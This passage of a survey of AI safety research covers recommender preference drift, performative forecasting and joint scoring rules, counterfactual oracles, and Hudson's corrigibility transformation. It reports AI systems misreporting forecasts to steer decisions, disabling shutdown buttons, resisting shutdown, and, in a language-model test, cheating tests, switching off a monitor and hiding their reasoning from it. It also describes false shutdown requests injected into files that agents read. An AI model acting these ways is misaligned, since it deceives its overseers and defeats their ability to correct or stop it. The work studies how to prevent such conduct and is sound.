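In the more complicated simulated recommender, users become more interested in whatever topic the system shows them, and they visit more or less often depending on how much they like its recommendations. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Context swapping didn't work well here, and Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. A learner eventually returns to each environment, so it can still benefit from what it did there. The environments also drift apart, so a learner's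 new environment is no longer a good estimate of what would have happened without that learner's influence.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as ordinary, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty but should not try to change preferences. They changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy, not how each recommender learned. The fixed baseline scored recommenders as if users' preferences had stayed as they were at the start. The policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

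Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift early on because it slowed learning, but increased it later because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

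Users' preferences still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. In this simulation, people come to like what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same thing. The path-specific objective removed only the extra drift that came from selecting recommenders for how predictable they made users. Drift isn't necessarily harmful, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't know how users' preferences ought to develop, so they couldn't calculate a "true" reward as they did for the person on the path.

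### What experiments cannot measure

The simulation's designers can run the same user twice to see what would have happened under the default. A real service can't do this, because each user sees only one post.

For a single decision, experiments can often fill the gap. The designers need to know how users in each mood respond to a post and how common each mood is under the default:

E[U(a, Z(ā))] = Σ E[U | a, z] × P(z | ā)

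where the sum is over the possible moods z. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, built a learning algorithm on this formula. It tries out different actions until it can name the best one with any chosen level of confidence, and they prove that it needs close to the smallest possible number of trials when the required confidence is very high. They tested it on a large set of advertising data. One possible use is to compare adverts while ignoring the advantage that some gain from their position on the page.

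The formula takes many trials to apply when the action almost always changes the delicate state. If only one user in a hundred stays calm after an outrage post, the recommender has to show the post about a hundred times to observe one calm user's response. The formula also assumes that no hidden factor affects both mood and clicks. For instance, the few who stay calm might be especially fond of the service and click more for that reason. Shrivastava and colleagues note that nobody can test this assumption from the data alone.

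Tasks with several steps pose a harder problem. Suppose that returning to the site leads to more clicks, a permitted route, but also affects the user's later mood, a forbidden one. To score the outrage post, designers need to combine the clicks from users who return after seeing it with the later mood those same users would have had after the digest. That mood depends on whether each of them would also have returned after the digest. If experiments show that 70% of users return after the outrage post and 80% after the digest, the share who would return whichever post they saw could be anything from 50% to 70%. More experiments would not narrow this range, because each user can be shown only one of the posts first.

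Experiments alone can't measure an action's effect through only the permitted route whenever one variable feeds both that route and a forbidden one. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the ordinary state at the next step is such a variable, so the problem arises for effects that extend beyond one step. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to use the forbidden route if the agent's action can't affect the estimate, although the agent may then choose worse actions.

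Medicine has the same difficulty. In *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) study rules for choosing each patient's treatment. They describe earlier work that chose HIV drugs by their effect on patients' immune cells, while holding how reliably patients took their drugs at the level it would have been under a reference treatment. When a treatment works through several such factors, fixing one requires a strong assumption, roughly that the treatment's effect through the other routes does not depend on what the fixed factor would have been. They conclude that the method is best suited to factors that are only weakly linked to the rest. Like the advertising work, theirs concerns a single decision, whereas a recommender interacts with the same people for years.

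### Who draws the diagram

Someone also has to decide which variables to include in the diagram and where to draw the arrows. Everitt and colleagues note that this is easier for the parts designers build themselves, such as the reward, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. A user's beliefs may be hard to observe even if the diagram includes them. Deciding which variables count as delicate is an ethical judgment. In the simulation, a designer who thought it wrong to cultivate loyalty would have had to classify loyalty as delicate.

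Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose designers treat political opinions as delicate but the list of accounts a user follows as ordinary. A recommender that gains by steering people towards extreme accounts will change their opinions too, without any incentive to do so. Influence can also persist through correlation when no causal path remains.

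The criterion also describes agents that are optimal for the objective as written, and training may not produce one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same diagrams to study whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly. In its example, a program answers questions about the weather from a list of measurements, and people reward the answers they judge correct. The program might report what it believes, or it might predict which answer people would judge correct. If people's judgements are always right during training, either approach gets full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest program. By the same reasoning, a recommender could do perfectly on a path-specific objective in training and still exploit people's moods in situations that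 training didn't cover.

### When influence is harmful without a motive

Removing the incentive makes people safer only if the remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type "Delete my repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents but would not stop an attacker.

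They think stability is a reasonable assumption for a reward program that designers can isolate, and perhaps for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The assumption fails in their own simulation, where showing people anything changes what they like. It would also fail if the posts a person finds most interesting also radicalise them, because a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do so by recommending those posts.

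A delicate state is by definition one that some deliberate actions would harm, so nobody can prove that it is stable against everything an agent might do. Its stability is a matter of degree and has to be judged from evidence about how the agent is likely to behave. Farquhar and colleagues add that the earlier methods they classify as path-specific objectives also depend on an unacknowledged assumption of stability.

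Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, agree that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers, in which a recommender and its users keep reinforcing each other's habits. They suggest adding other safeguards. One candidate, a side-effect penalty on changes in users' preferences, would discourage drift whatever its cause. But it would also put preferences back on a causal path to the reward, giving the recommender an incentive to keep people from developing new interests.

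## Can a forecaster be rewarded for accuracy but not for influence?

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it describes. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of a traffic jam forecast that sends drivers onto other roads and so prevents the jam. If designers reward a forecaster for accuracy, they also reward it for making the world easier to predict. They need an offset that removes the reward for influence and keeps the reward for accuracy.

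### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a number that depends on its forecast and on what then happens. One common rule, the Brier score, is minus the squared error. A forecaster that gives a traffic jam a probability of f gets −(1 − f)² if there is a jam and −f² if there isn't. If the true chance is p, its expected score is

−(p − f)² − p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if f equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting its real belief. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. The second part is the penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The forecaster can't change this penalty unless its forecast affects p.

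*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect p. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Their expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. The AI scores higher by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected score of −0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it makes a run as likely as any forecast could.

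Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only accurate forecast is not the best-scoring one. For a yes-or-no question, designers who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the forecast's error as small as they like, but only by making accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

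### Forecasting each option separately

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care reduces the risk from 90% to 20%. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% brings the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care.

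The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such questions have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Here the correct answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without it, whatever the forecaster reports.

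However, the forecaster can now gain by lying about the option that people don't choose. Suppose planners are choosing between two road layouts. The first has a 50% chance of a jam and the second has a 99% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the planners build the first road, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If it instead reports a 100% chance of a jam on the first road and 99% on the second, they build the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.01. The planners never discover the lie because they don't build the first road.

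*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) proved that this is a general problem. If a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a lone forecaster will lead them to the best option. Designers could reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, but then they would have to specify what they want. They could also choose among the options at random and give more weight to forecasts for rarely chosen ones, but then every option would need some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones.

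### Subtracting a rival's score

Hudson's offset is to use two or more forecasters and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. Suppose there are two, and they forecast f and g for the road that the planners build. The first forecaster's expected score is

[−(p − f)² − p(1 − p)] − [−(p − g)² − p(1 − p)] = (p − g)² − (p − f)²

The penalty for uncertainty, p(1 − p), is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. Making the road more or less predictable changes both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from doing it. The first forecaster still loses (p − f)² if it misreports, so it has a reason to be accurate.

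The planners also need a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, they judge each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it, so one honest forecaster is enough to stop the others from making a good option look bad by lying.

| Forecasts | Road built | First forecaster's Brier score | Rival's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | First | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
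| First forecaster gives the first road 100%, rival honest | First | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both give the first road 100% | Second | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| First forecaster honest, rival gives the first road 100% | First | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| First forecaster gives the second road 10%, rival honest | Second | −0.80 | −0.01 | −0.79 |

If both lie about the first road, either can gain 0.25 by telling the truth, so the lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and all forecasts for that option are honest. An honest forecaster's expected score is never below zero, and the scores add up to zero, so everyone's expected score in equilibrium must be zero. If a lie led to the wrong option, some forecaster could get more than zero by correcting it.

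The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about its own score, and that the decision-maker follows the rule for combining forecasts. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker judges options by expected utility. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that subtract the rivals' scores in this way can give the guarantee (apart from adjustments that depend only on the rivals' forecasts).

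Forecasts for the options nobody takes can still be wrong, but only within limits. Suppose a third road has a 60% chance of a jam and the rival forecasts 100%. The first forecaster could say 49%, so that the planners build the road. Its squared error would be about 0.01 and the rival's 0.16, so it would gain about 0.15. If the planners choose at random among the options they find acceptable, the forecasters have a strict incentive to forecast all of them honestly. This matters if developers use competing forecasters to train another model, because the training requires accurate forecasts for actions that nobody carries out.

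The list of options also has to be detailed. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the forecaster can still steer them towards a predictable dish. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts about each half, so about a thousand options need only ten comparisons.

### A small experiment

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly generated neural network. The training deliberately rewarded forecasters for their influence on the decision. Without the offset, they became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With the offset, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's utility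 kept rising.

In a second test, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Subtracting the score of an identical copy worked about as well as training them in a setting where steering brought no reward. Subtracting the score of a slightly different version of the same model reduced steering faster and further than training in that setting. Hudson suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate version a reason to get the neglected action chosen. These results support the mechanism, but the environment was tiny and both forecasters came from the same model.

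### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. With three, a pair can gain only at the expense of the third, and they can't do this if the third is honest and knows the true probabilities. Hudson finds that coalitions can even help when the decision-maker averages many forecasts, because a group can correct a shared error that no member could correct alone.

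But the offset doesn't penalise a lie that everyone tells. If both forecasters want the second road for reasons outside the score, they can give the first road 100% and still get zero each. Either could gain 0.25 by breaking the agreement, so they would need some way to trust or punish each other. Copies of one model might not need this, because if each reasons that the other will report whatever it reports, the difference is always zero and neither can raise its score by being honest. The offset works for copies only if each treats the other's forecast as fixed. According to *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer online account of the work, nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

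Unequal knowledge is a more basic problem. Suppose the rival knows nothing and gives every road a 50% chance of a jam, and the planners average the forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for the first road and 74.5% for the second, so the planners build the first and both forecasters get zero. If the informed forecaster instead gives the first road 100%, that road's average rises to 75% and the planners build the second. Its expected score is then (0.99 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.24, the same as it gained by steering without a rival. The ignorant rival's own score is always −0.25, so subtracting it leaves the incentive to steer unchanged.

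A forecaster with a partly informed rival gains by steering people towards the option that the rival forecasts least accurately. Copies of one model avoid this problem because they know the same things. Hudson looked for a rule that would guarantee honesty from forecasters with private information, and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that people's choice of an option reveals something about the other forecasts, so each forecaster has a reason to report what it would believe if it knew that people had chosen that option. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who share a starting point and repeatedly publish their forecasts could converge on the same beliefs, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead each other in the process.

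The offset also fails if a forecaster can do more than forecast. If everyone else expects Bob to win an election, a forecaster could forecast a win for Alice and bribe Bob to withdraw.

Boeken and colleagues remove the penalty for uncertainty without using a rival. They observe several cases in which people took the same action, estimate that penalty from how much the outcomes vary, and subtract it. Suppose two cities build the first road. Half the time exactly one of them has a jam, and half the time both or neither do. For an honest forecast of 50%, the penalty left after subtraction is −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, so it averages zero. An honest forecast for the second road also has an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice of road. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each action that people take, and a lie about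 an untaken option still carries no penalty.

### Answers that nobody reads

Designers can also score a forecaster only when its forecast had no influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

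The oracle can therefore get a reward only when its answer affects nobody. Its best answer is the expected outcome if the answer is erased, since that outcome doesn't depend on what the oracle writes. This uses effective disbelief, because the oracle acts as if nobody will ever read its answer.

In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after investors saw a forecast of 6. The only forecast that would have come true for that company after investors saw it was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that investors didn't see, but not for those they did.

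Sometimes people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that lead people to prevent them. An oracle rewarded for correctly predicting what actually happens would have a reason to avoid such warnings, because its prediction would be wrong if people acted on them.

The main drawback is that feedback is scarce, because only unread answers are scored. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, designers need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. More frequent erasures would speed up training but deprive people of more answers. People also can't ask again after an erasure, because the oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second answer. In the online discussion *Oracle paper*, one reader suggests making the oracle assume that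 all its later answers will be erased too. The reply is that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world, full of frustrated people who keep asking and never get an answer.

The oracle also can't help with questions whose answers matter only if people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if people would test the treatment even if the answer were erased, because otherwise there would be no result to score. For the same reason, the oracle can't forecast how people will respond to its own advice. The automated scorer also has to withstand manipulation by the oracle. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* considers this an unsolved problem if the oracle is superintelligent.

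Self-fulfilling forecasts can return when several such oracles are in use. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. When one answer is erased, people still read the other, so each oracle learns to predict a world that the other has influenced. With the profit formula from the experiment, an oracle whose rival publishes 6 would forecast 7.8. The rival would then forecast 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the two would keep raising their forecasts towards 10.5. The companies could prevent this by erasing both answers at the same time, but they would have to coordinate.

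For questions that need a published answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that can only choose from a short list of harmless answers. For example, it could pick one research project from a list. People would then fund that project and a random one from the list, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The short list limits what the oracle can do to its readers, but it is still rewarded for self-fulfilling answers. If people ask which share will rise most, it can name one that will rise because they buy it.

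## Can a goal be rewritten so that the agent accepts correction?

Designers can also use a forecast as an agent's entire reward. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes scoring each action by how well it would serve the agent's original goal if the agent refused every attempt to correct it. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting correction, so it accepts. Hudson aims for a corrigible goal, which gives the agent no reason to avoid changes to its goal that people request through designated channels. Shutdown counts as such a change because it amounts to giving the agent the goal of switching off.

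### A free way to refuse

Suppose the coffee robot's shutdown button now sends a request that the robot can refuse without penalty. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson's online account of the method, calls this a "Please Shut Down" button instead of a "Shutdown" button. The robot decides whether to accept a request when it chooses its action, before it knows whether one will come.

With the old button, the robot expected 9 from disabling it and 5 from leaving it alone. If the robot can go straight for the coffee and refuse any request, it expects 10, so disabling the button would lose it 1 and jamming the door would lose it 2. The robot also has no reason to take routes the designers haven't thought of, as long as they would reduce its reward. The designers now only have to correct the robot's choice between accepting and refusing requests.

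They correct it by basing both rewards on the action's value, Q, if the robot refuses. They then add a small bonus, δ (delta), for accepting:

Reward for refusing = Q(s, a, refuse)

Reward for accepting = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

| Action | Original goal | Same reward for accepting and refusing | With a bonus of δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | **10** | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight, accept | 5 | **10** | **10.1** |
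| Disable the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button first, accept | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight for the coffee and shuts down if someone asks. It gets the bonus even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. Provoking a request would reduce its reward by ½, from 10.1 to 9.6.

The agent must also be myopic, or it would have a reason to stay on and collect later rewards. Its behaviour remains far-sighted because Q includes all the later reward the action would earn under the original goal. MONA is similar but gets its foresight from an overseer's approval. Hudson uses the agent's own estimates because relying on people's would make the agent less capable. Q also assumes that the agent will refuse requests without penalty at every later step. Otherwise, the agent might give up some reward now to prevent a later request.

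The method also gives the agent no reason to build an arm that presses its own button when a coin lands tails. An agent that refuses shutdown still gets nothing on tails, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

### What the main theorem guarantees

Under Hudson's formal definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would not change if requests through the designated channels stopped working in some situations, whichever situations those were. The coffee robot with an ordinary button fails this test because it would stop disabling the button if the button no longer worked. With the rewritten goal, going straight and accepting is best whether or not the button works.

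The main theorem is that the rewritten version of a goal is corrigible if the original goal doesn't place value on keeping itself. This condition would exclude a robot that gets a reward for still wanting coffee. The proof is that each reward is calculated as if the agent refused the request, so what the request would do if the agent accepted it cannot affect the ranking of actions.

The theorem also covers performance if the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal it has. Under that condition, until a request arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues that goal directly and can refuse without penalty. The condition fails if people treat corrigible agents differently, but Hudson expects people would be more willing to cooperate with them. In the version of *Corrigibility Transformation* for a 2026 machine learning conference,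 Hudson adds that no other corrigible goal would lead to better performance.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the performance lost to a safety measure a "safety tax", and argues that this tax is high when agents are trained to have preferences only between lives of equal length. In theory, Hudson's method loses no performance until somebody asks for a change, although training the agent may take more computation or data.

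But the agent performs so well partly because, like Bob on the way to Tower Bridge, it never prepares for a change. A kitchen robot with a rewritten goal would leave a pan on a lit stove to save a few seconds, even if someone was about to switch the robot off.

### Interruptions partway through an action

A myopic agent with an ordinary reward has no reason to avoid being switched off after its current action, but it may have a reason to avoid being interrupted during it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for washing a stack of plates and 5 for drying one, and people interrupt either job half the time. If an interruption breaks the plates being washed but doesn't affect the drying, washing is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 on average and drying is still worth 5. The risk of interruption therefore leads the robot to choose drying over washing.

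With a rewritten goal, washing scores 6 because it is scored as if the robot refuses the interruption. Hudson proves that every rewritten goal allows mid-action interruption, in the sense that what an interruption would do never affects the agent's choice of action.

Hudson also proves that if the agent has enough actions available, only goals that are indifferent to consequences allow such interruption. Here, "indifferent" means that the reward may depend on an action's predicted results but not on its actual results. If the reward depends on actual results, some possible effect of an interruption will change which action is best, as the broken plates did.

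The rewritten goal qualifies because designers can give the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. This timing also removes a reason for the agent to tamper with itself. If the robot chose to rewrite its goal so that standing still scored 1,000, it would be rewarded for that choice under its old goal, before the change was made. The change would raise only later rewards, which a myopic agent doesn't count.

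### Successor agents

An agent with a corrigible goal might still build machines that ignore correction. Such machines may take fewer resources to build and may get more done because nobody can stop them.

Hudson deals with the second advantage by letting the agent refuse requests made to any agent it creates, any agent those agents create, and so on. A change to one of them takes effect only if that agent and all its active predecessors accept. The reward again assumes that the agent refuses everything, so the agent gains nothing from building agents that cannot be stopped. To deal with the first advantage, designers subtract a penalty from the reward if the agent creates an incorrigible agent. The penalty must be larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so.

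Suppose machinery that ignores shutdown is worth 100, while machinery that obeys is worth 99 if it finishes the job and nothing if people stop it, which they do half the time. The obedient machinery is then worth 49.5 on average, so the penalty for choosing machinery that ignores shutdown would have to exceed 50.5. If the reward is calculated as though the agent will refuse shutdown on the machinery's behalf, the obedient machinery is worth 99, and a penalty of 2 is enough.

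A smaller difference matters because the penalty works only if designers list every action that creates an incorrigible agent, and the agent has a reason to look for one they missed. In the example, the agent would give up as much as 50 to exploit a loophole if it lacked the power to refuse, but less than 1 if it had that power.

Nobody has a strict definition of creating an agent, which Hudson considers one of the two biggest theoretical limitations of the work. For instance, it is unclear whether writing a script that restarts a program every night would count. Hudson expects a trained model could learn the category from examples, and thinks it is safer to define it too broadly than too narrowly, because a broad definition only rules out some useful actions.

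Designers also have to build the system that lets one agent refuse changes to others. If the agent might do better by accepting some requests and refusing the rest, the designers have to compare every combination, and with 20 successor agents there are more than a million. Hudson is open to handling successors separately, as part of the wider problem of keeping an agent from doing anything irreversible.

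### Two small grids

Hudson first tested the method with a small neural network that received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal on a grid. On the way, it had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated channel for shutdown. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, and it could refuse shutdown from the designated tile without penalty. It was supposed to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

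The table gives results for tests in which the undesignated tile was already off. Hudson trained each version 64 times.

| Version | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten goal | 0% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Ordinary reward | 0% | 86% | 8% | 89% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 0% | 84% | 8% | 88% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 0% | 83% | 9% | 89% |
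| Unable to refuse | 80% | 0% | 2% | 70% |

The last row is good evidence for the reasoning behind the method. Agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile, while those that could refuse without penalty never did. When the designated tile was off, the agents with the rewritten goal reached the goal every time, so the rewrite didn't make them worse at the task.

The agents with an extra reward of 128 should in theory have stepped back onto the tile until it shut them down, but they didn't learn to. This suggests that the training was too short for the agents to learn everything the rewards encouraged. Hudson also set δ at 8, a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal. Any positive bonus should be enough in theory, but the experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn from a small one.

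In the second grid, the agent got a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit if it accepted. Ordinary agents refused these updates. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly left the supervised fruit alone, picking an average of 0.3 in the most abundant grid, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. Agents with the rewritten goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests.

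Agents given a fixed reward of 64 for being updated did almost as well as agents with the rewritten goal where fruit was plentiful. Where it was scarce, only 74% of the fixed-reward agents accepted an update, compared with 95% of the others. The fixed-reward agents also often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit, which reflects the incentive to cause a change that fixed payoffs create.

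### A test with language models

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench. Each problem's tests conflict with its written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests run. Hudson prompted the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat.

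One prompt gave the model the goal of passing the tests without getting caught and let it turn off the monitor with a simple command. Another offered the same command but replaced that goal with a version of the rewritten goal. This prompt told the model to think and write as if it were going to turn the monitor off, but to leave it on.

| Model | Turned off the monitor: original goal | Rewritten goal | Concealed its reasoning when cheating: original goal | Rewritten goal | Cheated successfully: original goal | Rewritten goal |
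|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

Across the three models, the rate of turning off the monitor fell from 73.4% to 1.0%, and concealment fell from about 17% to 0.1%. Cheating stayed near 90%, as the theory predicts, because the rewrite should leave the original goal in place.

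The fall in the first rate is weak evidence for the method, since the second prompt told the models to leave the monitor on. The fall in concealment is more interesting because neither prompt forbade hiding anything. But telling a model to think as if the monitor will be off comes close to telling it not to bother hiding anything. Nearly all the concealment also came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

That model's results also raise a doubt about the first step of the method. An agent that can turn off the monitor without penalty should have no reason to conceal its reasoning. In a third version of the test, which had no command for turning off the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 concealed its reasoning in 42.3% of the cases where it cheated. With the command available, the rate was 46.6%. Concealment fell only when the instructions changed. The command may have failed to reduce concealment because hiding its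 reasoning has almost no downside for a language model, so it has little reason to stop. The monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat despite the concealment.

Ordinary instructions can have similar effects. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned, while solving maths problems, that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

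Whether a model complies with a shutdown request also depends on the setting. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests in one set of programming tasks and 11.7% in another. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out that a prompt is never the only influence on a language model. A model trained to complete every objective might delay a shutdown that its prompt told it to carry out quickly.

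Hudson's test therefore shows that current models can understand a description of the rewritten goal and act on it. None of them was trained on the rewritten reward, so the test gives no evidence about what goals that reward would produce. Hudson expects that reward to encourage acceptance even in models that don't consistently pursue any goal, because it favours accepting with every action.

### Where the guarantee runs out

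If the coffee robot could disable its button without losing any reward, disabling it and accepting would be worth 10.1, the same as leaving the button alone, so the rewritten goal would give the robot no reason to prefer either. Hudson therefore wants the agent to lose reward if it disrupts the designated channels, and suggests using many of them, such as several buttons, a spoken code phrase, a time limit and a switch that shuts the agent down if anyone interferes with the others.

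The theorem also doesn't rule out the weakness that Carey found in compensating payments. If the button contained parts worth ½ to the robot, taking them would be worth 10.6, and the robot would dismantle the button.

The robot also has to believe that its refusals work. If it thinks a refusal succeeds with probability q, going straight and refusing is worth 5 + 5q. Disabling the button is worth 9, so the robot prefers to refuse only if q is above 0.8. If a more capable robot could disable the button while losing only 0.1 in reward, q would have to be above 0.98. Hudson suggests calculating the reward as if the refusal succeeds, which would remove this incentive to disable the button.

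To learn what happens after a refusal, the agent must sometimes actually refuse during training. Hudson conjectures that the refusal rate could fall towards zero, and suggests making each refusal independent of the others so that people can repeat an important request. At a refusal rate of 5%, three requests in a row would fail about once in 8,000 times. A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objects that the agent would need a lot of training while free to refuse, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replies that a model that already understood the world well would need much less, and that training any advanced AI outside a simulation raises similar difficulties.

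Errors in the estimate of Q don't weaken the agent's preference for accepting correction, because the same estimate appears in both rewards. But they can make the agent choose the wrong action, including one that blocks requests. The network that estimates Q might also be rewarded for inaccurate estimates of actions the agent doesn't take, so Hudson proposes using two competing networks, as in joint scoring rules.

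The method's other major theoretical limitation is its reliance on causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action only by what it causes. Hudson expects training to produce agents that reason this way. The commenter disagrees, arguing that language models can adopt other decision theories and that training adjusts a whole policy, not a single choice.

People must also use the designated channels, because the agent may still resist correction by any other route. The agent also has to recognise a genuine request. Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in the files and data that agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but without a way to check, it also failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests in the same set of tasks. A tool for verifying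 signatures reduced this failure rate to 11.7%.

A corrigible agent with a bad goal still pursues it until someone intervenes. Hudson's online account gives the extreme example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is partway through taking over the world. If its goal were corrigible, it would stop when somebody said "please stop", but the rewritten goal would not have kept it from starting. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. People may also depend on a system so heavily that shutting it down would be worse than letting it continue, or may not understand its work well enough to know what to change.

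## When can an incentive not be separated from the goal?

Each offset so far has a drawback. An indifferent agent doesn't prepare for a button press, and Hudson's rewritten goal works only if the agent is myopic. Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024), by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, help to explain why. They show that an agent that meets certain conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of its own shutdown button, and any useful agent would seem to meet those conditions. Designers who want an agent to leave the button alone must make it break at least one of them.

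### Three theorems about a button

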